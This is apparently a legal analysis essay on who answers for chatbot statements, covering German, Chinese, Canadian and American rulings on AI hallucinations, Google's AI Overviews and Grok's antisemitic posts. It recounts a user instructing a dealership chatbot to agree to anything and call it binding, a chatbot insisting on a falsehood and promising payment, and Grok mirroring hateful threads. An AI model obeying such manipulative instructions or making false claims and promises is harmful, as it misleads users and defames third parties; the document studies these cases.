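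If the federal judges hear the case, they could uphold the order on the judgment's alternative reasoning, which leads to the same result. They might then leave open whether a deployer is always responsible for claims its chatbot makes up. The court in Hamm also relied on the European Union directive behind the German statute. Because that directive defines commercial practices very broadly, the court's main argument could be useful in other member states too.

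### Do customers trust machines more than people?

Aesthetify's last defense was that the false titles would not have influenced anyone. It argued that customers know AI makes mistakes and would in any case look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were accurate. The judges rejected this, saying that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answers because people generally see machines as less prone to error than humans. They added that if customers distrusted chatbots, Aesthetify would hardly have installed one.

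The court cited no research for this, and the remark about installing a chatbot proves little, because companies also use chatbots for being cheap and available at night. Experimental results are more mixed.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) gives some support to the court's view. The researchers asked 202 people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph, showed them advice, and let them revise their estimates. Everyone saw the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from other people. On average, the first group moved 45% of the way towards the advice and the second group 30%. But guessing a weight is a numerical task, and people may feel differently about a company trying to sell them something.

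In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues tested that situation with more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls. Chatbots that did not say they were machines sold as much as proficient employees. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who were told considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, which is roughly the opposite of what the Hamm court assumed. The calls predate today's language models, and customers have since become much more used to talking to AI.

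A third experiment is closer to Aesthetify's business. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people without medical training to evaluate answers to health questions. Doctors wrote some of the answers and a language model wrote the rest, which physicians sorted by accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the two sources apart. They found even the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and often said they would follow them.

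People can therefore be suspicious of machines in general and still believe a fluent answer to their own question. This supports the court's conclusion, though not its generalization. The association needed only to show that a false title could affect someone's decision to book, not that patients trust a chatbot more than a receptionist. A patient who has just read a confident "yes" has little reason to check the doctor's profile.

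A warning might not change this. Eckert notes that the AI label EU law has required since August 2, 2026, does not show whether a particular answer is right. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic problems and visual estimates, and tested three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model. A clinic's patients might likewise start to doubt the chatbot's correct answers about opening hours, and still have no way of knowing that the specialist title was false.

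Warnings may not protect a company from blame either. *Rage Against the Machine* (Pavone, Meyer-Waarden and Munzel, 2023) compared customers' reactions to service failures by chatbots and by human employees. Customers blamed the company more when a chatbot failed them, apparently because they thought the chatbot had little intention or control of its own.

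## A promise invented by a chatbot: the Hangzhou ruling

In June 2025, a Chinese man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan, and it gave him false information about the college's campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. He sued the company behind it for 9,999 yuan and lost.

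Air Canada and Aesthetify both had to answer for what their chatbots said. Chinese law may be more lenient toward AI companies, which may partly explain why Liang lost, but Liang would probably have lost in Canada too.

### The campus and the 100,000 yuan

Liang was helping a younger sibling choose a college. The app he used was a general-purpose assistant for writing and looking things up. The same company built the language model and ran the app, so it was both provider and deployer. Reports do not name the company.

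Accounts of the error differ slightly. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a campus that did not exist, while Li's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (2026) describes a wrong location for the main campus. Liang checked elsewhere and confronted the chatbot. "You liar! There is no such campus," he wrote, according to the news site 环球网's *如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元”,全国首例因“AI幻觉”引发的侵权案在杭州宣判* (2026). The chatbot replied that the campus did exist, made its promise, and told him he could sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the mistake only after Liang gave it the college's official admissions information. He filed his claim in that court on July 25.

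CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI“Hallucinations* (2026), an analysis by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the judgment to December 2025 and cites a court notice published on December 29. The press began covering the case in late January, and some accounts date the ruling to January 2026. Neither side appealed. The full judgment was still not public in February 2026.

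Liang argued that the company owed him money because its chatbot had promised it, and that the false information had harmed him.

### Why the promise did not bind the company

In Chinese law, a binding promise requires a declaration of intent, a statement showing that someone means to take on a legal obligation. The court held that an AI cannot make such a declaration. Judge Xiao, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, told 环球网 that the Civil Code recognizes only natural persons, legal persons (such as companies) and unincorporated organizations as holders of civil rights.

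This meant that the chatbot itself owed Liang nothing, but a chatbot has no money anyway. Liang needed the promise to count as the company's. The court gave four reasons why it did not, which appear in a detailed account in a provincial legal newspaper, 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026):

1. An AI has no legal personality, so it cannot act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
2. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey an intention to pay.
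3. Neither general opinion nor business practice gave Liang a reasonable basis for relying on a randomly generated promise.
4. The company had never indicated to anyone that AI-generated content would bind it.

The first reason is weak on its own. A ticket machine has no legal personality either, but its owner cannot take your money and refuse you a ticket for that reason. The other three are stronger because they concern what the company had done and what Liang could reasonably believe. Lawyers ask much the same questions about authority when a human employee makes an unexpected promise.

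### Actual and apparent authority

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) quotes the definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law on people who act for others. Under this definition, agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so.

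Actual authority depends on what the principal has told the agent. Instructions never cover everything, so the agent also has implied authority to do what they reasonably believe the task requires. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal tells an agent to send a document overnight and spend no more than $100. The agent may choose the courier, but an agent who spends $150 has exceeded their authority and may owe the principal the extra $50.

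Apparent authority depends on what outsiders can see. Suppose a shop puts a clerk behind a desk marked "Refunds" and privately tells him never to approve more than $50. A customer asks for $80, and he agrees. To hold the shop to this, the customer must show that

1. the shop did something to suggest that the clerk could approve refunds,
2. she believed that he could approve this one, and
3. her belief was reasonable and came from the shop's conduct, rather than only from the clerk's own assurances.

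The desk and the sign meet the first requirement, and $80 is an ordinary refund, so the shop has to pay. The private limit doesn't matter because the customer could not have known about it. The shop can take the matter up with the clerk afterwards.

Software cannot be an agent in this sense because it cannot consent to the relationship or repay the $50 it overspent. Riedl and Desai point out that human agents who misbehave may face financial and even criminal penalties, which have no effect on a program. The Restatement's commentary therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument.

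A company therefore gains little by pointing out that its chatbot is not an agent, because courts can still ask whether a reasonable customer would have understood the chatbot's message as the company's own offer. The shop clerk example is a good guide to the answer. A system prompt that forbids refunds is like the private $50 limit, since customers cannot see either. A chatbot's claim to have authority, like a clerk's, is not enough on its own to prove that it does.

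### Rules for contracts that machines make

American lawmakers dealt with a simpler version of this problem in the 1990s. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, is now law in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, a person can make a contract with an "electronic agent", which is legally a tool despite its name. Two such programs can also make a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, according to the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*.

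The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Their standard example was an online bookseller whose website takes and confirms orders. They assumed programs would stay within preset instructions, but foresaw that software might one day learn from experience, and expected courts to adapt. Section 14 thus removes the excuse that no employee saw the message. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the message was an offer, and on what terms.

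The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 with newer systems in mind. The Model Law is a template that countries may enact, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. A surprising result does not by itself prevent attribution.

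Under Article 8, which is optional, the customer may not rely on the system's action if the company could not reasonably have expected it *and* the customer knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. A company therefore cannot avoid being bound just because its chatbot surprised it. The parties may also agree on a different rule. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, are drafting standard terms for businesses that want to do this.

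### A refund, a car and a wager

Suppose a customer's $200 coat arrives late, and the retailer's chatbot tells her she can keep it and get $40 back. She can reasonably believe this, because the retailer put the chatbot on its support page to handle complaints like hers, and shops often make such offers. Even if the system prompt prohibited refunds, she had no reason to suspect it, so Article 8 would not help the retailer. Common-law courts generally enforce a promise only if the person who received it gave something up in exchange, and she does so if she keeps a coat she could have returned.

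The second offer really happened. In December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website. A visitor named Chris Bakke told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV that sells for more than $50,000, and said his maximum budget was $1. The chatbot agreed and added that the offer was legally binding. Bakke posted the exchange online, where it spread widely, but he did not get the car.

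No reasonable customer would believe that a dealer wanted to sell a new Tahoe for $1, though its chatbot might well seem entitled to discuss prices, and Bakke had supplied the legal language himself. Under long-standing contract law, people cannot bind someone to an offer that they know to be a mistake. Section 14 would not change that, since it leaves this question to ordinary contract law. If the chatbot had offered $1,500 off to someone who had simply asked about discounts, the dealer would have been in much the same position as the retailer.

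Article 8 applies less clearly to Bakke's case. He obviously knew that the dealer did not expect to sell a car for $1, but the dealer must also show that it could not reasonably have expected its chatbot to agree. A dealer could plausibly argue that in 2023, but one that put up an unrestricted chatbot today would struggle to do so. Such a dealer might lose the protection of Article 8 through its own carelessness and have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which the article leaves in place.

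Liang had a better case than Bakke in one respect, because published accounts do not suggest that he asked the chatbot to promise him money. But the company offered the app for finding information, and those accounts do not suggest that users could settle claims through it. The only sign that the chatbot could commit the company to a payment was its own statement. The sum was also far out of proportion to a mistake about a campus. Although a user might reasonably have wondered about the promise, he could hardly have relied on being paid.

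Article 7 probably would not even attribute the promise to the company. The company deployed the app but was not using it to negotiate with Liang, who was using it to look up a college. In a common-law court, Liang would also have had to explain what he gave in return for the promise.

The court's position seems consistent with this. According to 环球网, the judge cautioned that AI-generated statements may still bind a company in settings such as customer service, where users can reasonably rely on them. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes from the ruling that "AI providers are not bound by hallucinated promises", but a retailer with a support chatbot would be taking a risk if it acted on that summary.

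### Fault and loss

Second, Liang argued that the false answer had made him miss a chance to apply, wasted his time and cost him money. The court first had to decide whether he needed to prove fault. A defect that caused harm would be enough if the chatbot was a product, but if it was a service, Liang had to show that the company had been careless.

The court chose the second option. Chinese regulations describe generative AI as a service, and the judges thought a general-purpose chatbot had no specific use or workable quality standard. They added that its answers are not normally very dangerous and that the company has limited ability to foresee or control them. They also worried that liability without fault could hold back the industry, which is an argument about economic policy more than about Liang's case.

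The company's duties varied with the type of content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in 浙江法治报 that the court considered a company at fault if its chatbot produces content that the law prohibits. For accuracy, a company only has to take reasonable measures, which include warning users and adopting the techniques that its competitors commonly use.

The company had put warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen. According to a later article in 浙江法治报 (2026), they told users that the content was for reference only and should be checked carefully. The company also used retrieval to improve accuracy. CTILS adds that the company had completed the required national security filings and gave the court evidence of several layers of safeguards. Air Canada had offered the Canadian tribunal no such evidence about its chatbot. The Hangzhou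 judges found that the company had taken reasonable care.

Liang also offered no evidence of a loss, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. That is unsurprising, because he had discovered the mistake himself. He spent time checking, but anyone choosing a college should probably look at its official website anyway.

### Was the court right?

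The ruling on the promise is easy to defend. If every sentence a chatbot generated bound the company behind it, people would try to get chatbots to make promises. Bakke needed only two messages to get his. A thousand users who each obtained a promise like Liang's could claim 100 million yuan in total without having lost anything.

There are also good reasons to require fault. A general-purpose chatbot takes questions about every college in the country and many other subjects, and CTILS reports that the court considered it technically unfeasible to check all the answers. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 浙江法治报 that holding developers responsible for the accuracy of everything would be neither realistic nor reasonable, though they could not use this as a blanket excuse. Liability without fault would also encourage precautions, since fewer errors would mean fewer payments.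 But where no known technique prevents an error, it would mainly add to the expense of answering questions.

The best objection is that the company could have prevented this promise without knowing anything about colleges. Statements that commit the company to pay, refund or sign something form a small, predictable group. An instruction or a filter could easily stop many of them, much as Aesthetify had one added for specialist titles within weeks. Published accounts of the ruling discuss warnings and general accuracy measures, but do not mention whether the judges considered such a safeguard.

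Sixth Tone describes a similar case, in which an AI offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and proposed a date for signing the contract. The deal never happened. The offer was more believable than the one Liang received because companies do pay for writing. Someone in the guard's position might give up other opportunities while waiting for the money.

Measuring care by what competitors do is also questionable. If a whole industry neglects a cheap precaution, every company in it will look careful. An American appeals court rejected this kind of defense in 1932, in a case about tugboats that had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The warning on Liang's screen was also a common precaution, but like Europe's AI labels, it did not show which answers were wrong, and wrong answers were not rare. 浙江法治报 cites a February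 2025 report from a Tsinghua University team, in which several popular models had hallucination rates above 19% on a test of factual accuracy.

These objections would not have won Liang his case, because he had no loss to recover even if the company had been careless. For the same reason, the ruling is a poor guide to what would happen if someone missed a real deadline. CTILS considers it an open question what safeguards a company would need if a hallucination seriously harmed a vulnerable user. The court said that services for health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship must meet higher standards. Although the company won, it adjusted its algorithm after the case, according to 环球网.

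### Liang in Canada, Moffatt in Hangzhou

DLA Piper takes the German and Canadian rulings as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The Hangzhou court put more emphasis on how generative AI differs from fixed content. But the claimants might well have got the same results in each other's courts.

In British Columbia, Liang would have had to prove negligent misrepresentation. He could have shown that the chatbot's answer was false, but his claim would have failed because he had not relied on it and had lost nothing. In Hangzhou, Jake Moffatt's case would have been close to the situation in which the judge said an AI's statement may bind the company, because an airline's customer service chatbot had described a modest refund on the airline's own tickets. Moffatt had also bought the tickets and could prove the loss. Even good testing records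 would not have shown that Moffatt was unreasonable to believe the offer.

National law matters more in the comparison with Hamm. The German consumer association did not have to prove fault or loss because it sought an order to stop, whereas Liang sought money. But the facts also differed. Aesthetify's chatbot described the clinic's own doctors, whose titles the clinic knew, while offering appointments with them. The chatbot Liang used described a college its operator did not run. If the college had put the same chatbot on its admissions page, it could not have argued that it had no practical way of knowing where its campuses were.

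## Google's AI Overviews and the law of publishers

Jake Moffatt and Liang each complained about an answer to their own question. AI systems also answer questions about other people, who may never see the answers. On January 20, 2026, a Google search for the German word for "scam" and Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, brought up a text that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, particularly subscription traps, which get customers to unknowingly sign up for paid subscriptions.

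The text was an AI Overview, a summary that Google's language model writes and Google places above its ordinary search results. The overview had confused the publisher with other companies. The publisher and a subsidiary sued, and on May 28 the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making most of the accusations (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The court treated Google as the author of the overview, although Google saw itself as an intermediary.

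### Publishers and intermediaries

A publisher decides what appears and is responsible for it from the moment of publication. If a newspaper prints a false accusation, the lack of a prior complaint is no defense, and quoting someone else often isn't either. An intermediary stores, transmits or points to what others have written. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, give the example of a phone company, which is not liable for what its customers say to each other.

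Web hosts and search engines handle far more text than any staff could read. European law therefore usually makes them liable for other people's content only after notice. Once they learn that something is unlawful, they must remove it or block access to it.

Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that German law separates direct from indirect "interferers". In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine, as an indirect interferer, has to act only when someone alerts it to a violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that people could not sensibly use the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check every page would threaten the search engines' existence. A search engine also has no contact with the people who wrote those pages, so it can hardly check whether what they wrote is true.

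As a direct interferer, Google had to defend the accusations themselves and could not win just by showing that the violation was not obvious, as an indirect interferer could.

### The complaint of February 2

Both overviews in the case cited as their first source a law firm's article that warned about another business and did not mention the publishers. Similar names probably caused the confusion, since the second overview, from January 26, listed a different company's name as another name for Verlagshaus24. Google's autocomplete also suggested the word "scam" to anyone who typed in the shop's name, including users who had no prior suspicion.

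On February 2, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter and an email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used to resubmit the complaint. On February 10, a search still produced a similar text. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

Later versions of the overviews correctly told users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that this removed any risk of repetition. But Google, like Aesthetify in the Hamm case, had not signed an undertaking, and the court thought the old claims could come back.

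The order covers eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. For each breach, the court can fine Google up to €250,000 or detain its managers for up to six months. The court refused to limit the order to Germany.

### Why the court called the overview Google's own

The judges began with the overview's wording. Unlike a list of links, the overview answered the question with "Yes", sorted the accusations under its own headings and gave readers advice, such as not to pay unjustified demands. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the AI and was the only one with influence over its algorithms.

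Above all, the overview contained claims that were in none of the linked pages. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies. This also answered the arguments from 2018. Google could find the mistake by comparing the overview with the linked pages, without contacting any author. And people can use a search engine without an AI summary, as they did for more than two decades.

The court added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue. The law firm had written a warning about someone else, and only the overview applied it to the publishers. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, a false accusation against a company could stay up if disproving it took some effort.

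The invented connection and the lack of anyone else to sue are strong reasons to treat an overview as Google's own statement, but they apply only when the AI adds something false. Suppose an overview accurately summarizes a blog post that falsely accuses a baker of using spoiled eggs. Google has invented nothing, and the baker can sue the blogger. Only the argument about the overview's wording and structure would still make the accusation Google's own.

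In the Munich case, Google pointed to customer reviews complaining about unanswered inquiries and about subscriptions that were paid for but not received. The court replied that Google had adopted these complaints by using them to make its own claims. Because these claims damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough.

The law treats a newspaper in much the same way. A reporter who has only a few anonymous reviews to go on should not write that a shop ignores letters, but can often report that some customers complain that it does. An AI Overview could make the same distinction, and users would lose very little.

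### The claims that failed

The publishers lost on two points. One was their request that Google stop saying they worked with a debt collection agency mentioned in an overview. The court thought the claim was not damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, so the publishers had to show it was false, and their sworn statement did not mention the agency.

They also objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. The court rejected this objection, reasoning that the claim appeared in neither overview and that readers could at most infer it. This looks like a mistake, since the screenshot in LG München I ends with a warning to be extremely careful with Verlagshaus24, because this was "a well-known scheme" that sold subscriptions dubiously and ran debt collection. Perhaps the judges thought the sentence described a scheme and not a company, but few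 readers would have noticed the difference.

The court accepted that Google can in principle invoke freedom of expression, although Security Management reports that AI statements have no free speech protection under the ruling. The court classified the main accusation, that the shop was known for dubious practices, as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh. But this opinion rested on a false connection between companies, and the court gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and nobody at Google held it.

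### Google's case

Google argued that it runs a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information. In this view, an AI Overview is a more convenient results page, and its links make clear where the content comes from. A spokesperson said in a statement carried by Security Management that overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web".

This is a reasonable description of an overview that sticks to its sources. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) compares the Munich judgment with a case of this kind that Google won in Berlin four days later. A perfume maker had objected to overviews that named cheaper imitations of its brands. The court found that the texts largely matched the search results, with a link for each statement, and that users would see them as search information and not as Google's advertising. The Decoder, in *Google appeals ruling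 that made it directly liable*, calls this the opposite conclusion and expects Google to cite it. But the Berlin case was about trademarks, so the court asked whether Google had used the brand names to promote its own business, and a search engine can publish a false accusation without promoting anything.

Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The Munich judges compared users who read only the overview with people who read only the front page of a newspaper. If a headline makes a complete accusation, German courts hold the paper responsible for it even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. In this case, the links might even have made things worse, because someone who opened the first source would have found a lawyer's detailed warning and could easily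 have assumed that it was about the same company.

The warnings help Google even less. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that overviews now end with a line in small gray type, "AI responses may include mistakes." The judgment does not make clear whether this line appeared in January, and the court found nothing in the text to suggest that it might be unreliable. TCI Law suggests putting a prominent notice at the top. That might change how a court reads an overview, but it would do little for the publisher. Moffatt lost money only because he believed the chatbot, but a publisher loses the sale even if a customer only half believes that its shop is a scam, because the customer will still buy the book elsewhere.

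Google also said that the complaint had not shown an obvious violation, since Google could not know whether the companies were connected. This would be a good argument if the connection had appeared on someone else's web page, but Google's own system had made it, and an employee could have opened the first source and seen that it did not mention the publishers.

Google has publicly emphasized that false answers are rare. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the "vast majority" of answers are accurate. According to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), Google regards occasional misreadings as inherent to all search features. A low error rate is a good reason to keep the feature but, like a newspaper's general accuracy, it is less relevant to an order to stop making one particular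 false claim. German law does not require fault for such an order.

Finally, Google told the court that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search at all, but it offered no evidence.

### What the Munich judgment leaves open

The judgment is narrower than some headlines suggested. The judges said it might be worth considering a rule that Google must check an overview only after someone complains. They did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained twice. They rejected only the further condition that the violation must be obvious. A higher court could uphold the result and still give Google some time to react.

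Google announced in June that it would appeal. It had one month to take the case to the Higher Regional Court, and TCI Law did not know whether Google had done so. The order is also only a preliminary injunction, which a ruling in full proceedings may replace.

Vetrugno sees German courts converging and groups the judgment with the Hamm ruling and a Hamburg order about the chatbot Grok. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court had already accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the claim because the text was not false. But the Aachen court that ruled against Google in September 2026 relied on the older duty to check. Because Google lost under both approaches, the disagreement matters most for the period before anyone complains.

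### Section 230

American law protects intermediaries more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". American courts have generally applied this even after the service receives a complaint, so a review site can usually leave a defamatory review online, and the victim has to sue the reviewer.

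For AI, the important word in the statute is "another". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If an overview quotes a review word for word, the reviewer provided the information. If it invents a link between two companies, no one else provided that information, and Google would have a hard time claiming protection. An accurate paraphrase of a false blog post is the difficult case because Google chose the words for an accusation the blogger made. It was also the difficult case under the Munich court's reasoning.

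Without Section 230, a company would still have a good chance of winning a defamation suit, because American law requires proof of fault, even against a newspaper. A private individual generally has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false, or had serious doubts about it and published it anyway. This requires clear and convincing evidence.

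In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court found neither negligence nor actual malice. It also gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings and to the journalist's disbelief of the answer.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over answers from its AI systems, including Bard, the chatbot that came before Gemini. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Bard allegedly spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked Starbuck to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him.

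On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit against Google. Adams wrote that the case opened "a new frontier for defamation law" but could be decided at this stage on ordinary precedents. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that the alleged facts are true and decide whether they could support a claim, so the ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone.

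One of those allegations is that Google deliberately built a bias against Starbuck into its model, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Adams called the theory "sensational" but, before the two sides had exchanged evidence, would not rule out that the AI could understand its own programming.

This is still weak evidence. A chatbot can also make up the reason for a mistake, and it normally has no access to records of its developers' decisions. Starbuck is also asking the court to rely on the chatbot's statements about Google while arguing that it makes up crimes. Google's internal documents would be a much better source, and the ruling gives Starbuck a chance to request them.

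### Actual malice when nobody knew of the sentence

Starbuck is probably a public figure, so the case may depend on actual malice. A court can look at a human reporter's notes and emails to find out what she knew. Presumably no one at Google read Bard's sentences before users did.

Starbuck's lawyers could argue that the model itself "knew" the truth because its training data included accurate articles. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which created the actual malice rule, suggests that this argument would fail. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that its own archive contradicted. The Supreme Court held that the archive did not prove actual malice, because the knowledge had to be in the minds of the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. Accurate articles in a model's training data are in much the same position as the articles in that archive.

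Google's knowledge that its AI makes mistakes should not be enough to establish actual malice either. Every newspaper editor knows that the paper will print some errors next year. If that knowledge counted as recklessness, anyone who operated a chatbot would be acting with actual malice, and the rule would no longer protect anybody.

A complaint provides a better basis for finding actual malice. Suppose Starbuck sends Google court records showing that he has never been convicted of anything. An employee reads them, the company does nothing, and a month later the chatbot repeats the accusation in new words. Nobody at Google knows about the new sentence, but someone responsible for the system knows that the accusation is false. It would make sense to treat this as actual malice. Otherwise, a company could escape liability because its model rarely phrases anything the same way twice.

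A complaint without evidence should not be enough, because people also complain about true statements. A company that seriously tried to suppress the accusation and failed is careless at most. But in a clear case, the American rule would be close to the one the Munich judges considered, with liability starting after notice.

American courts also accept deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. If managers switched off a check because it flagged too many accusations against real people, a jury could conclude that they seriously doubted the accusations and chose not to find out whether they were true.

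### Should AI count as a human writer?

Sanders and the security expert Schneier welcome the Munich judgment. They argue that a company would be liable for inaccuracies if it hired people to write its summaries, and should not escape liability by using a machine. Otherwise the law would reward companies for replacing writers, lawyers and doctors with AI, because they would both save money and avoid liability.

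In tests, about 10% of AI Overviews contained mistakes. With more than five trillion searches a year, that rate would mean about 16,000 false summaries per second if every search produced an overview. Not every search does, so the true number must be lower, but even a tenth of it would be a lot.

The comparison with human writers is convincing on attribution but less clear on fault, because an American publisher is not liable for everything its writers get wrong. A newspaper can be liable when its reporter knowingly lies about a politician, because the reporter knew the claim was false, but if a chatbot makes the same claim, there may be nobody whose knowledge counts. Applying the existing rules equally to both would therefore still favor using the chatbot. This supports Schneier and Sanders's worry about incentives, but fixing those incentives would take more than calling the company a publisher.

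The best objection to liability is that it would also suppress true warnings. TCI Law notes that Google could avoid nearly all such cases if its AI said nothing negative about anyone, but then the AI could not tell a user that a suspicious email was a phishing attempt. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) similarly predicts that answer engines will become cautious and stop naming ambiguous businesses.

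Suppose Google's AI gives 100 warnings about different companies, and five are false, but Google cannot tell which. A false warning may lead to an expensive lawsuit. A true one saves users money but earns Google almost nothing. Google would do best to drop all 100, although users might be much better off with them. Newspapers face the same incentive, but they publish fewer accusations and can investigate each one.

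Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses of AI may no longer be commercially viable and write, "We're OK with this outcome." They accept it a little too easily, since some of the harm would fall on people who are scammed. But this objection is weaker for AI Overviews than for search as a whole. If Google showed no overview, the law firm's warning would still appear in the search results, under the right company's name.

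Google also has options between making an accusation and saying nothing. It could attribute complaints to the people who made them and have software check whether a cited page names the person or company in question. In Munich, that check would have caught the false link to the other companies.

Google could be strictest with the most serious accusations. Schneier and Sanders mention Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who sued in Ontario after an AI Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender. Users would lose very little if Google's AI never made such a claim without a reliable source that was clearly about the same person.

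## Grok's account on X: posts, an injunction and an apology

Google places its AI Overviews on its own search pages. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts publicly from its own account on the social network X. Three episodes in 2025 and 2026 raised the questions of whether xAI must answer for those posts and whether they reveal anything about what xAI knows, regrets or plans. Many news outlets missed the second question.

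### How the account works

X users have been able to ask Grok questions by tagging @grok in a post since March 2025, according to Heise's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. A language model receives the post and the surrounding thread, and the model's reply appears publicly under the account's name. X's help page says Grok can also search the web and public posts before answering.

*Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on @grok in the last week of August 2025. Over three months, the account answered 62% of such posts. At that rate, it posts about seven replies a second, too many for xAI to have staff read each one first. Half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after two days. About a fifth of the interactions involved checking a fact, and some users treated Grok as a "Platform Insider", the paper's term for a source of detailed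 information about X and its users.

When the researchers looked for the replies again after 48 hours, they could not retrieve 15% of them. In most of the cases they checked, the user's own post was gone too. Someone who is the subject of a false reply may therefore find no trace of it.

KitchenAid's followers could assume that a person had typed each post. The model's text appears on @grok, but xAI has sometimes published its own notices there under the same name and picture.

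### July 2025: sixteen hours of old instructions

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". In some cases, users had not asked for such content. xAI paused the replies that evening. Late on July 11, @grok posted a notice apologizing for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the notice's explanation at length.

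At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some code that @grok depends on, and the update brought back instructions the company no longer used, which were live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers then tested the instructions to find which ones had caused the trouble, and blamed three passages. One told the model that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

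None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, but an instruction to match a thread's tone makes Grok more likely to use words like those in the thread. An instruction that is harmless in a thread about football can therefore make hate speech more likely in a thread already full of it. xAI acknowledged that the instructions had reinforced whatever leanings users had brought into a thread.

Musk had said on July 9 that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which put more of the blame on users. The notice was more candid, because xAI had written the instructions that made the model so compliant.

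The company said it had removed the old code, restructured the whole system and would publish the new system prompt. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"*, the revised instructions tell the model to look for sources that represent all sides of controversial questions and allow it to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer. The model should still not avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well supported. The Decoder considers the stray instructions a flimsy excuse, because Musk has openly promoted Grok as a political counterweight to other chatbots. Both explanations could be right, since a company that wants its chatbot to be provocative has less room for error when it writes the instructions.

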